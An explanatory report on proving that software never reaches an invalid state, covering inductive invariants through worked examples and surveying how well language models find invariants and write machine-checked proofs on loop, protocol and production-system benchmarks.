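# Whether AI-assisted formal verification can reliably establish that a software system never enters an invalid state

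## What does it take to prove that a program never enters an invalid state?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a precise written description of what it must do. Engineers use it mostly for software whose faults do wide damage, such as compilers, cryptographic code, operating system kernels, and the protocols that keep groups of computers in agreement. The idea dates from the 1960s. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached to every point in a program a statement that must hold whenever execution passes that point, and constrained the choice of statements by placing a condition on each command.

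Formal verification stayed rare for decades because the proofs took so much work. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), an article from the project behind the Dafny verification language, reports that the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler proved correct, have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. Language models have reduced that work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) of the company Runtime Verification write that, with AI doing much of the proof work, they now attempt targets that were out of reach a few years ago. The language model writes the proof, and a separate program checks every step. A proof must meet the same three conditions whether a person or a model wrote it.

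### States, steps and safety

A program's state is everything its next step depends on, including the values of its variables, memory and registers and its current position in the code. *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (Owicki and Lamport, 1982) defines a state as a value for every variable plus the set of actions that may run next. A step takes the program from one state to another. The usual formal model (mathematical description) of a program is a transition system, which specifies the possible states, the states in which a run may begin, and which states can follow which. A state is reachable if some chain of steps leads to it from a starting state.

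Whoever builds the formal model decides how much detail it includes. UT Austin's *Lecture 3*, notes for a course on programming languages, treats one pass through a loop as one step and a single variable as the whole state, although a real machine makes many smaller changes to its registers and bytes during that pass. This model is detailed enough to prove properties of the variable, but not of the bytes.

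An invalid state is one that the specification rules out. The claim that a program never enters one is a safety property. Owicki and Lamport's examples include mutual exclusion, where two processes are never in their protected sections at the same time, and absence of deadlock, where the program never reaches a state from which no step is possible. One finite run that ends in an invalid state is enough to refute a safety property. Liveness properties, which say that something good must eventually happen, can't be refuted this way, because the good thing might still happen later in the run. A program can satisfy a safety property such as mutual exclusion without making progress, for example if its lock never lets any process in.

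Some safety properties, such as that nobody withdraws money before logging in, seem to concern the history of a run rather than any single state. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, points out that extra variables turn any safety property into a statement about individual states. In this example, one variable that records whether a login has happened is enough.

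### The three conditions

An invariant is a statement that is true in every state the program can reach. Proving one directly would require following every possible run, and there are usually infinitely many. A proof can instead use an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after any step from any state that satisfies it. Howell and Kapritsos (2022), in *Formal Verification of Systems Software*, write the whole proof as three implications. Below, s is a state, s′ is a state one step later, Inv is the inductive invariant and Safe is the safety property.

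| In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- |
| Init(s) ⇒ Inv(s) | Every starting state satisfies the invariant. |
| Inv(s) ∧ Step(s, s′) ⇒ Inv(s′) | If a state satisfies the invariant, so does every state one step later. |
| Inv(s) ⇒ Safe(s) | No state that satisfies the invariant is invalid. |

The University of Washington's *Lecture 4* shows that these conditions suffice by induction on the length of a run. Every reachable state is reached by some run of n steps. If n is zero, it is a starting state and satisfies Inv. If n is larger, the state just before it is reachable in n − 1 steps and so satisfies Inv by the same reasoning, and the last step preserves Inv. Every reachable state therefore satisfies Inv, and no state that satisfies Inv is invalid. The proof also covers programs that never stop, because n can be any length.

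This approach requires reasoning only about single steps, not whole runs. However, the step condition applies to every state that satisfies Inv, and Lamport stresses that this includes states no execution can reach. A statement can therefore be true throughout every real run and still fail the step condition.

### Two workers and a lock

A small program shows this (Howell and Kapritsos teach with a similar one). Two workers share a lock. Each worker is either idle or inside a protected section, and the lock is either free or held, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. At the start, both workers are idle and the lock is free. If the lock is free, an idle worker can enter and take the lock in a single step. A worker inside can leave and free the lock in a single step. The safety property is that the workers are never both inside.

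| State | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Lock | Possible next states | Reachable | Never both inside | Never both inside, and lock held if anyone is inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (start) | idle | idle | free | B, C | yes | yes | yes |
| B | inside | idle | held | A | yes | yes | yes |
| C | idle | inside | held | A | yes | yes | yes |
| D | idle | idle | held | none | no | yes | yes |
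| E | inside | idle | free | A, G | no | yes | no |
| F | idle | inside | free | A, G | no | yes | no |
| G | inside | inside | held | E, F | no | no | no |
| H | inside | inside | free | E, F | no | no | no |

Only A, B and C are reachable, because from A either worker can enter, and then the only possible step is for that worker to leave. The safety property holds in six of the eight states, all but G and H, so it holds in every reachable state.

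The candidate statement is not inductive, though. In state E, worker 1 is inside while the lock is free, so worker 2 can enter and both will be inside. E is a counterexample to induction, meaning a state that satisfies the candidate statement but has a next state that does not. F is the same case with the workers swapped. The proof fails on E and F even though no run ever reaches them.

The remedy is to strengthen the invariant. This program works because the lock is held whenever a worker is inside, so the invariant should include that: the workers are never both inside, and if either is inside, the lock is held. Four states satisfy this invariant, A to D, and A is the starting state. From A, a worker can enter, which puts the program in B or C, with one worker inside and the lock held. From B, worker 2 cannot enter because the lock is held, and when worker 1 leaves, the program returns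 to A. C works the same way with the workers swapped. From D, nothing can happen, because the lock is held and nobody is inside to free it. Every step from one of these four states therefore leads to one of the four. The third condition follows immediately because the invariant contains the safety property word for word.

The proof needs both clauses, because the added clause would not have been enough alone. "If anyone is inside, the lock is held" is also true in G, where both workers are inside. From G, one worker can leave and free the lock while the other stays inside, which makes the clause false.

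State D is unreachable and harmless here, but it is a deadlock. To prove that this program never deadlocks, the invariant would need a further clause, "if the lock is held, somebody is inside", to exclude D. It would then describe exactly the three reachable states. A different safety property can require a different invariant even when the program and its runs stay the same.

### Loop invariants

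Programmers mostly meet invariants in loops. The Dafny article has a good one, a loop that finds the integer square root of a whole number N:

```
r := 0
while (r+1)*(r+1) <= N
    r := r + 1
```

When the loop ends, r should satisfy r² ≤ N < (r+1)². The loop invariant is r² ≤ N. It holds at the start because r is 0. The loop makes another pass only if (r+1)² ≤ N, and that pass replaces r with r+1, so the invariant holds for the new r. The loop ends only when (r+1)² > N, which together with the invariant gives the desired result. These are the same three conditions, with one pass through the loop as the step. Lamport generalizes the connection by adding a variable for the point that execution has reached, which lets all of Floyd's statements, one for each point in the program, be combined into a single inductive invariant.

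Loops have counterexamples to induction too. *Decidability of Inferring Inductive Invariants* (Padon, Immerman and colleagues, 2016) gives a loop that starts with x = 1 and y = 2 and on each pass adds y to x and then 1 to y. x stays positive, but "x > 0" is not inductive, because from x = 1 and y = −5 the next value of x is −4. In a real run y is never negative, so the invariant has to exclude negative values of y, as "x > 0 and y > 0" does.

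### Testing, bounded model checking and proof

A table can list every state of a system that has only eight, but sixteen 64-bit registers have 2^1024 possible combinations of values, and many formal models allow infinitely many states. Verification methods should therefore be compared by how much of the state space they cover.

The Washington lecture illustrates the difference with a robot on an infinite grid. The robot starts at the point (0, 5) and must stay out of a circle of radius 3 around the origin. Each move takes it either one square north or one square diagonally southeast. A tester tries some of the possible routes. If one enters the circle, the tester has found a fault, but if none does, an untried route still might.

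Bounded model checking covers every route up to a chosen length. With a limit of 20 moves, there are more than a million routes, and the tool turns them all into one logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when some route enters the circle. It then passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether many kinds of formula are satisfiable. The result gives no information about the 21st move.

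The proof takes two lines. The inductive invariant is x + y ≥ 5: the sum is 5 at the start, a move north raises it by one, and a move southeast leaves it unchanged. All points with x + y ≥ 5 are more than 3.5 from the origin, hence outside the circle. That covers every route of every length. (The robot also shows the usual trap. "Outside the circle" is not itself inductive, since a robot at (0, −4) could step north into the circle, although no robot that starts at (0, 5) ever gets there.)

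Bounded model checking of software unrolls each loop a fixed number of times. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a guide to one such tool, the verdict is "false" if the solver finds a run that violates the specification. Otherwise, it is "true" if every loop is finite and the bound covers it completely, and "unknown" if not. A program with an "unknown" verdict may still have a bug beyond the bound. *CBMC* (2023), on another such tool, includes a program in which a bound of one finds no bug and a bound of two exposes one.

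When a program's loops have a fixed length, a bounded check can be a proof. The tool adds an unwinding assertion to each loop, which checks that the loop never repeats more times than the bound allows. If these assertions pass, the guarantee is unconditional for that program. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) explains this using ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers, whose loops always run over 256 coefficients. Much verified C code has fixed-length loops like these. An operating system runs until someone switches it off, so verifying it requires finding an inductive invariant.

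### Why no algorithm finds every invariant

Finding the lock's invariant took a small insight, though checking it was routine. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program.

Suppose an algorithm could take any program and safety property and always either return an inductive invariant or correctly report that none exists. Every safe program has an inductive invariant because, as Padon and colleagues note, the set of all its reachable states meets the three conditions. The algorithm would therefore decide whether any given program is safe. If the invalid state were defined as "the program has halted", the algorithm would decide whether any given program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

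Finding invariants can be hard even for simple programs. Shoham (2018), in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants*, proved that inferring an invariant is undecidable even when the program, the property and the invariant use only linear arithmetic on whole numbers. Blass and Gurevich (2001), in *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants*, constructed a program with one loop and three variables that only adds one, doubles and halves. The program provably runs forever when started from zero, but for every loop invariant that proves this, no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary state satisfies the invariant.

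Checking a proposed invariant is often easier than finding one. For programs that manipulate linked lists, Padon and colleagues identify a class of invariants for which a computer can always check a candidate, but no algorithm can always determine whether a suitable one exists.

These limits apply to people and language models as much as to conventional search programs. Nobody has a method that always works, but there may still be one that works on most of the programs people actually write. There is some reason to expect one, because programmers usually have a reason for believing their code is correct, and the inductive invariant is that reason stated exactly. Stating it exactly is slow work. The UT Austin notes describe strengthening invariants as a skill rather than a mechanical procedure, and *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*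 (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work often takes weeks to months of expert effort for a distributed protocol.

### Propose and check

Two kinds of tools do the checking. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, the author writes the proof, and a small part of the assistant, the proof kernel, accepts or rejects it. An automated verifier such as Dafny, or Verus for Rust, automates more of the proof. The programmer annotates the code with a specification and invariants, and the verifier turns these into logical formulas for an SMT solver, commonly Z3. To test the step condition, the solver looks for a state that satisfies the invariant but has a next state that does not. If it shows that none exists, the condition is proved. If it finds one, that state is a counterexample to induction. Under the rules in *Invariants*, a page of the Verus manual, the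 user supplies a separate small proof for each way of starting and each kind of step, so the lock would need one each for starting, entering and leaving.

A language model reads the program and the specification and proposes an invariant or a piece of proof. The checker accepts the proposal or returns an error, which the model uses to try again. The Dafny article describes an early version of this loop, dafny-annotator. It gets five candidate annotations from a language model, tries each one everywhere in the program it is allowed, keeps the first that Dafny can prove, and repeats this for up to five rounds. For the square root program, the missing annotation is one line, the invariant r² ≤ N.

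The checker rejects wrong guesses, so they only waste time. An unreliable author can therefore produce a reliable proof, provided the trusted base is correct. The trusted base is everything else that must be right for the proof to be true of the running system. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the result shows only that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms, where an axiom is a statement the checker accepts without proof.

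A failed proof attempt is harder to interpret than a successful one. The Dafny article gives three possible reasons why a verifier might reject a program: the specification is wrong, the code is wrong, or the annotations are missing. In the lock example, if the programmer forgot to make workers test the lock before entering, both can get inside, and no invariant can prove the program safe. If the program is right but the candidate is just "never both inside", the proof fails because the invariant is too weak. Even with the right program and the right invariant, the proof can fail because the solver ran out of time or the language model did not find the argument. A counterexample to induction is not enough to identify the cause. If its state is unreachable, the usual remedy is to strengthen the candidate. If its state is reachable, the program can reach a state in which the candidate is false.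 That means a bug if the candidate is the safety property itself, but if the candidate has further clauses, the program may be correct and one of those clauses wrong. Deciding whether a state is reachable is the same undecidable problem as before. The advice in the Washington lecture is to look for a reachable violation first and to strengthen the invariant only if that search finds none.

Cao and colleagues tested a language model that failed because of wrong clauses of this kind. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a protocol by which several computers decide together whether to commit a transaction, asked it for the complete invariant, and returned a counterexample after each failure. It ran out of time after 44 attempts. Its candidates had 13 to 26 clauses, many of them correct, but they kept including some that were false in a reachable state, and the counterexamples didn't identify which ones.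 The researchers then had a control program present one bad state at a time and test each proposed clause separately. The task then took 171 seconds and two calls to the language model. The way the checker reports errors can therefore matter as much as the quality of the guesses.

### What it cost people: seL4

Before language models, people had to do the proposing themselves. The standard measure of the effort involved is seL4, a microkernel, or an operating system kernel cut down to the few functions that must run with full access to the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report a machine-checked proof in Isabelle that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as an abstract specification describes. This result is much stronger than a single safety property. If the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and the startup code are correct, it implies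 that the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and never gets stuck in an endless loop. The proof covers both buggy and malicious programs running on the kernel, because the formal model lets them change anything they have access to, in any way.

The team worked in two stages, first from the abstract specification to a detailed executable one, then from there to the C code. At each stage they showed that every step of the more detailed version corresponds to a step of the more abstract one. They needed more than 150 invariants. Some are simple, such as "the idle thread is always idle". Others relate distant parts of memory. For example, if a token exists that permits a reply to some thread, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Every kernel operation must preserve every invariant, including those that seem unrelated to the operation. In the first stage, the team spent 80%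 of its effort on the invariants.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which about 9 went into reusable tools and libraries and 11 into work specific to seL4. Including libraries and generated parts, the proof is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. Student projects and a port to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before the main verification work began, and verification then found 144 more. Many were simple typos, but often serious enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole.

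Changing the kernel also took a lot of work. When the developers added those single-use reply tokens, they altered less than 5% of the code, but the tokens broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about one person-year. Klein and colleagues expected that a team that already had the tools and method could verify a similar new kernel in 6 person-years.

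## How well do language models find inductive invariants?

Invariants took most of the effort in the first stage of the seL4 proof, so how much of the work language models can take over depends largely on how well they find invariants. Researchers have tested this mainly on loops in short programs and on protocols that coordinate several machines. Language models now find the invariants for nearly all textbook loops and most of the classic protocols. They are less reliable on formal models of production systems. In November 2026, the best language model proved 31 of 70 properties that researchers had selected because they were hard.

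### Correct invariants and useful ones

A loop invariant can be correct but too weak to prove the desired property. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that must end with x different from 700. The invariant "x > 0" is correct but doesn't rule out 700. The invariant "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" does, because 700 is a multiple of 7. Wei and colleagues call an invariant strong if it is enough to prove the property. Correct invariants are easy to produce, since any statement that is always true, even "x = x", counts as one.

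The first systematic test of language models on this task, by Pei and colleagues in 2023, scored only correctness and measured it unreliably. It compared the language model's invariants with the output of Daikon, a tool that runs a program on some inputs and reports patterns in the values it observes. Those patterns can fail in other runs. The comparison could also reject a correct invariant because it was written differently, such as "a > 0" where Daikon had "a ≥ 1", although the two are equivalent for whole numbers.

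*Quokka* replaces this with two checks by a conventional verifier, UAutomizer. One checks whether the candidate is true whenever execution reaches the loop, and the other checks whether UAutomizer can prove the property by assuming the candidate. If both succeed, the property is proved. If the property fails even under the assumption, the program has a bug, because an assumption can only remove runs. Any other combination is inconclusive. The candidate doesn't have to be inductive, because UAutomizer also searches for invariants and may find the missing part. The test therefore measures how much a hint helps a strong verifier, and giving a useful hint is easier than writing the whole inductive invariant.

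The benchmark has 866 C programs with loops, averaging 52 lines, from an annual competition for verification tools. Some have several loops or functions, arrays or pointers. Of nine language models, OpenAI's gpt-5.2 (December 2025) did best. UAutomizer confirmed gpt-5.2's candidate invariant for 710 programs, compared with 342 for the small Llama-3.1-8B. But gpt-5.2's hints led to few new proofs. With a 60-second limit, they led to proofs for 21 programs that UAutomizer could not solve alone, and with a 500-second limit, for only one.

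Drawing eight candidates from gpt-5.2 and keeping the one that gave the fastest result raised these gains to 25 and 3. That comparison favours the language model, since eight candidates mean sixteen verifier queries running at once against a single ordinary run. The hints mostly saved time on programs that UAutomizer would have solved anyway. They helped more on programs chosen for their difficulty. UAutomizer alone solved none of these in ten minutes, but with gpt-5.2's hints it solved 24, averaging about 29 seconds each.

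Wei and colleagues read 50 cases in which the verifier ran out of time and found that most involved weak candidate invariants rather than false ones. In 23 cases the language model had repeated, or nearly repeated, the property it was supposed to help prove, and in nine it offered something trivial, such as a simple bound. Seven candidates were false. Five were strong, but the verifier still timed out. In the remaining six cases the property itself was false, so no invariant could have proved it.

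The systems of 2023 and 2024 did much more processing of the language model's output. Loopy collected many candidate invariants and discarded the ones that failed. LEMUR treated each candidate as a new goal that might need further invariants, and backtracked when it got stuck. LaM4Inv split candidates into pieces, filtered the pieces with bounded model checking, and recombined those that passed. Wei and colleagues argue that better language models make this extra processing unnecessary. With a 60-second limit, LEMUR rerun with gpt-5.2 solved 13 programs that UAutomizer did not solve alone, while their simpler method solved 20 when the prompt included two worked examples.

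### Checking the language model's reasons

When a candidate fails, the language model needs to know why. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, get this information by checking the language model's own argument. Their example is a loop in which m is a positive whole number and each pass unpredictably adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it:

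```
a := 0; j := 1
while j <= m
    a := a + 1  or  a := a - 1
    j := j + 1
```

After the loop, a must lie between −m and m. GPT-4o proposed three invariants: a lies between −(j−1) and j−1, j is at least 1, and m is positive. All three are true and every pass preserves them, but they don't prove this bound. The loop ends when j > m, and the invariants don't rule out j = m + 50, which would allow a to be as large as m + 49.

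When the language model was told only that its invariants were insufficient, it replaced the first one with the property itself. That property is not inductive, because when a = m, another pass through the loop could add 1 to a. LORIS, a method by Li and colleagues, instead asks the language model to explain step by step why its invariants should be enough. A second session translates each step into a logical implication, and an SMT solver checks the implications one at a time. In this example, one step went from "j > m" to "j = m + 1", and the solver rejected it. LORIS reported that step as the error. The language model then added the missing invariant, j ≤ m + 1, and the proof succeeded.

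LORIS checks each step of an argument separately and ignores the argument's overall structure. Later steps can still use the conclusion of an invalid step, so that one mistake doesn't hide others.

The main test used 460 C programs, each with one loop and one function. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, LORIS solved 445 of them at least once in five runs, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded. With the same model, LaM4Inv solved 414 and its successor Clause2Inv solved 409. Of the 445 programs LORIS solved, GPT-4.1 solved 305 on its first attempt in at least one run and the other 140 only after feedback. On 50 further programs with non-linear arithmetic, the best result was 47 solved. A successful run with GPT-4.1 cost about four cents.

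The translation into logic is unreliable. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 18 wrong. These errors can't cause a false invariant to be accepted, because Frama-C, a separate verifier for C, checks the final answer against the program. They can only lead the language model to repair a correct step or miss a real mistake.

Some failures need more than local repair. In one program, a branch that makes y negative can never run, because its conditions contradict limits that hold throughout the loop. The language model treated the branch as reachable and wrote invariants for negative y. After feedback, it adjusted those invariants but still treated the branch as reachable. In another program, a flag decides whether k stays at 0 or j stays equal to 2k + 2. The language model proposed "j = 2k + 2 or k = 0", which is true in every run but not inductive, since it doesn't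 link either case to the flag. When the step condition failed, the language model weakened or deleted the statement, although the right repair was to strengthen it by mentioning the flag.

Results on small Dafny programs are similar. For *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Faria, Trigo and colleagues removed all annotations from 110 programs, mostly textbook exercises such as binary search and bubble sort, with about 23 lines of code each. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel, had to write the specifications, the loop invariants and any helper steps that Dafny's solver needed. They succeeded on about half the programs at the first attempt and on 98.2% within eight rounds of repair. The helper steps caused a disproportionate share of the difficulty. Only ten of the programs were new, so the language models may have seen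 many of the others in training.

The best of these loop results come from language models released in 2025, and current models are considerably stronger. The bigger limitation is that a benchmark loop of 20 or 50 lines has little of the shared memory, unusual data structures or interaction between distant parts of the code that made the seL4 invariants laborious.

### Invariants for any number of machines

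Distributed protocols are short but hard to prove correct, because the invariant must describe many machines at once and the messages between them, and it must hold for any number of machines.

Leader election in Raft, a protocol for keeping logs identical across a group of servers, is a good example. Raft divides time into numbered terms, and a server that gathers votes from a majority becomes leader for that term. The safety property, that no term has two leaders, is not inductive. Suppose one server is already leader without any recorded votes, and another has votes from a majority in the same term but hasn't yet become leader. The property holds because there is only one leader, but the next step can create a second.

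*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools) strengthened the property for the version of Raft in the database etcd. The agent's invariant adds that every leader has votes from a majority of servers and that each server votes for at most one candidate per term. Any two majorities share at least one server, however many servers there are, so if a term had two leaders, some server would have voted for both, which the invariant forbids.

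### How IC3 builds an invariant

Language models can propose such an invariant whole, or a search algorithm can prompt them for one piece at a time. The most successful algorithm for building invariants piece by piece is IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011. It keeps a sequence of statements called frames. Frame F₀ describes the starting states, and each later frame Fₖ must be true in every state the program can reach in at most k steps, though it may also be true in some states the program can't reach. IC3 starts each new frame as the safety property alone, then strengthens it.

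In the example of two workers sharing a lock, F₀ contains only the starting state A, where both workers are idle and the lock is free. F₁ begins with all the states that satisfy "never both inside", which are A to F.

1. Block a bad state. A solver looks for a state in F₁ from which one step leads to an invalid state. It finds E, where worker 1 is inside, worker 2 is idle and the lock is free. It then looks for a step from F₀ into E and finds none, because A leads only to B and C. IC3 can therefore exclude E from F₁. Had it traced a path back to a starting state, it would have found a real bug.
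2. Generalise the blocking clause. Excluding states one by one would take forever in a large system. E is described by three facts, and IC3 tries dropping each of them. Without "worker 2 is idle", what remains still matches neither A nor anything one step from A, so that fact can go. Without "worker 1 is inside", the description would match A, and without "the lock is free" it would match B, so those two stay. The resulting clause is "if worker 1 is inside, the lock is held". State F leads to the same clause for worker 2.
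3. Push the clauses forward. F₁ now contains only A to D, and none of these leads to an invalid state. IC3 opens F₂ and checks whether every step from F₁ preserves each clause. Both clauses pass, so IC3 copies them into F₂, which makes F₁ and F₂ identical.

When two neighbouring frames are identical, every step from a state in the frame ends in a state in the frame. This satisfies the step condition, so the frame is an inductive invariant. In this example, it is the same invariant as in the hand proof.

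IC3 struggles with the second step when it is applied to protocols. Dropping facts works well when a state is a list of yes-or-no facts, as in the lock or a computer chip, but the state of a protocol contains sets of machines, votes and messages. Dropping facts from one bad state with three particular servers doesn't readily give a clause like "every leader has votes from a majority".

### Where the language model goes in

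Cao and colleagues use a language model for that one step and a conventional program for the rest of IC3. Their system, IC3Syn, works on protocols written in TLA+, Lamport's language for formally modeling concurrent and distributed systems. The language model receives the protocol's formal model, the current bad states, and lists of earlier clauses that turned out true or false, and it returns 10 to 15 candidate clauses.

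Two checkers then filter the proposed clauses. TLC checks every reachable state of a small instance with a fixed number of machines, and discards any clause that is false in one of those states. Apalache uses an SMT solver to test whether a surviving clause can be added to the frame. If no clause is good enough, IC3Syn collects more bad states and shows them to the language model together, because a pattern is easier to see in several examples. If that fails, it excludes just the bad states it has found, so on a finite instance the search ends even when the language model contributes nothing useful.

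In the commit protocol that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed on when working alone, the first bad state had a single machine that had received the abort signal while the flag set by any failure or "no" vote was still off. One clause that excluded this state was "either no machine has received the abort signal or all have". The search took seven rounds, and in five of them a clause from an earlier round was enough.

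Cao and colleagues compared IC3Syn with several conventional tools on 29 protocols for consensus, locking, leader election and similar tasks. Each tool had ten minutes per protocol, or two hours for the hardest two.

| Method | Where its clauses come from | Protocols solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | language model inside IC3 | 29 of 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash | weaker language model inside IC3 | 27 of 29 |
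| IC3PO | IC3 that exploits symmetry between machines | 26 of 29 |
| Endive | combinations of building blocks that experts choose | 24 of 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | whole invariants, revised after each counterexample | 23 of 29 |
| SWISS | exhaustive search through templates | 17 of 29 |

The conventional tool IC3PO did nearly as well, and on most of its protocols it took less than five seconds, while IC3Syn took between half a minute and a few minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 alone solved 23 protocols, most of them in under 20 seconds. Only IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 solved the last two, a variant of the consensus protocol Paxos and a protocol from MongoDB's replication layer, so the combination is worth the extra time on the few protocols that nothing else can solve.

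The MongoDB protocol lets the group of voting servers change during elections, and the property is again that each term has at most one leader. The invariant took 75 minutes to find. Its simpler clauses concern single servers, such as the clause that every configuration number is at least 1. The hardest relate servers to groups of voters. One requires that, for any two servers s and t, every group able to elect s contains a server whose term is at least as late as t's or whose configuration is newer than s's. Without a clause like this, an out-of-date leader could gather its old voters again. Endive failed on this protocol even when the researchers gave it 38 hand-made building blocks.

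IC3Syn searches only instances with a fixed, small number of machines, and an invariant that works for three servers may fail for five. Cao and colleagues therefore used TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+, to check proofs that the invariants are inductive for any number of machines. TLAPS accepted a proof for each of the 29 protocols. Agents wrote most of these proofs. The MongoDB protocol's proof has over 3,000 lines, none of which a person wrote directly.

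Other groups have tried the same division of labour on hardware designs. *CIll* (2026) uses a language model to turn counterexamples to induction into helper invariants. In *Agentic-IC3* (2026), an agent guides the search as it runs and can withdraw an earlier proposal that doesn't help. It solved 10 of 14 designs, including four that none of the three comparison tools solved. *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance* (2026) combined language-model hints with a modified IC3 engine, so it tested whether the hints contributed to the gains. Without them, the modified engine was faster on some designs and slower on others, so the engine alone doesn't explain the improvement.

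### Proofs when the invariant is given

Even with the right invariant, a protocol's step condition can be far too large for a solver to prove at once. In TLAPS, the person writing the proof has to divide it into smaller claims until solvers can prove each one.

In *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (December 2025), Zhou and Tripakis tested proof writing separately. They supplied the invariants for 26 protocols and asked language models only for the proofs. When asked for a whole proof at once, the best of six models proved four of the 26, GPT-5 proved one, and four models proved none. The main obstacle was grammar. Only 16% of GPT-5's proofs, for these protocols and 93 mathematical theorems combined, were grammatically valid TLA+. Few TLA+ proofs exist for language models to learn from.

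Their own method uses the language model only to list smaller claims in a fixed format. A conventional program translates the list into TLA+, has TLAPS check that the smaller claims imply the larger one, and repeats the process on each smaller claim. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, this proved 13 of the 26. A simple script with no language model proved 10 by looking up the relevant definitions and passing everything to the solvers. So in late 2025, language models added little even when somebody else had found the invariant.

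This changed within a year. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) translated TLA+ formal models into the language of Verus and, in October 2026, reported results for eleven language models on 40 tasks. The language models received the formal model and the property with the proof left blank, so they had to find any auxiliary invariants themselves. Opus-5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro solved all 40, given three tries with up to ten rounds of corrections each. Grok-4.5 solved 38, and the older DeepSeek-R1 solved seven.

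The perfect scores are partly due to the choice of tasks. Strelbytska and colleagues picked the 40 from properties that their own system, which runs on Anthropic's Opus, had already proved. Ten of them require only that variables keep the right type. In the larger and more informative run, the system proved 3,094 of 5,160 properties that a conventional program had translated into usable Verus tasks. Some of the others may be false, and Strelbytska and colleagues write that they can't reliably distinguish a false property from one that is merely hard to prove. They also don't guarantee that a translation means the same as the original. Their proofs are about translated formal models, and they leave the connection to running code for later work.

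### Formal models of production systems

*TLAPS-Bench*, from November 2026, is the hardest of these tests and uses the newest language models. It has 265 properties of 95 formal models in TLA+. Agents must find the invariants and write the complete TLAPS proof, and they can use TLC and Apalache to test ideas.

Cheng and colleagues retire problems once agents can prove them. These include the Bakery and Peterson algorithms for mutual exclusion, two-phase commit and several versions of Paxos, which earlier researchers had used as test cases for years. Agents also proved properties that nobody had formally proved before, including all the target properties of three write-ahead logs, where a database records each change before making it.

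The current test set consists of 70 properties of 12 formal models that remain difficult. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of the 70 in at least one of three runs, and GPT-6 Astra proved 30. Because easier problems are excluded, these scores understate how well the same language models do on protocols in general. The runs cost $329 for Sol and $1,086 for Astra, both at their highest reasoning effort.

Some of the formal models follow real implementations closely. A tool generated the 601-line model of etcd's Raft from the source code. Sol proved that each term has at most one leader and that servers' logs match in the way Raft requires. It failed to prove that servers agree on committed entries, or that a committed entry is never lost, which is what database users most need. Even a complete set of proofs about the formal model would not show that the model matches the code.

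Inductive invariants are harder to find for formal models of implementations than for models of the protocols behind them. In the protocol description of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed programs, a server that has fallen behind copies the leader's whole log. The implementation can also send only the missing entries, cut off conflicting entries, or transfer a snapshot, and the invariant must still hold after each of these steps. Sol proved none of the properties of either version.

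Astra proved two properties of the ZooKeeper implementation, both about having a single leader, by finding a better invariant. The older GPT-5.6 Terra had written separate invariants for transactions, queued messages and synchronisation, and used up its budget after about 13,000 lines without proving either property. Astra's invariant treated a recorded vote and an acknowledgment still in transit alike, as claims of support for a leader. Astra then had to show only that each action preserves these claims, and one argument covered many actions.

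The attempts also revealed errors in the formal models. Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems while preparing the tasks. In one case, an agent discovered that MongoDB's formal model allowed a single transaction to read data as of two different times. Earlier model checking had missed this error because it used only one router, and the error requires two.

Most failed attempts, counting those by the weaker language models, ended with an incomplete proof. The agent either never found a strong enough invariant or proved some useful facts but didn't connect them to the property. In another 537 attempts, the agent passed the entire property to the automatic solvers without dividing it up, often after its own argument had stalled. Astra came close on a database protocol that is supposed to make simultaneous transactions behave as if they ran one after another. Its plan was sound. It would give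 each transaction a rank that rises along every dependency, so that no cycle can form. It proved the supporting facts, but then repeatedly submitted the whole step condition to the solver as a single claim, which the solver never proved.

No language model solved the Wildfire problem, which Lamport and colleagues set in 2001. The problem is to prove that a system of processor caches obeys the Alpha processor's memory rules. An invariant must connect every value read to the write that produced it, and order simultaneous operations in a way the rules allow. Sol made the most progress by dividing the problem into runs with and without memory requests, and proving the case without them.

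## How well do they write proofs about systems that people have already verified?

Experts have spent years proving theorems about real operating systems, storage systems and libraries, and their finished projects are useful for testing language models. Researchers delete the human proof of a theorem, keep the code and the specification, and ask a model for a new proof, which a proof checker accepts or rejects. Because the theorem has already been proved, a failure normally reflects a limitation of the model rather than a false theorem.

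This design tests only proof writing and leaves out most of the other work in a project like seL4. People have already chosen the specification, structured the code to make proofs feasible, and fixed the bugs that would have made the theorems false. Often they have also supplied the lemmas, the smaller statements that a larger proof relies on. In a safety proof, these often include the strengthened invariant, so a language model given the lemmas may never have to find it.

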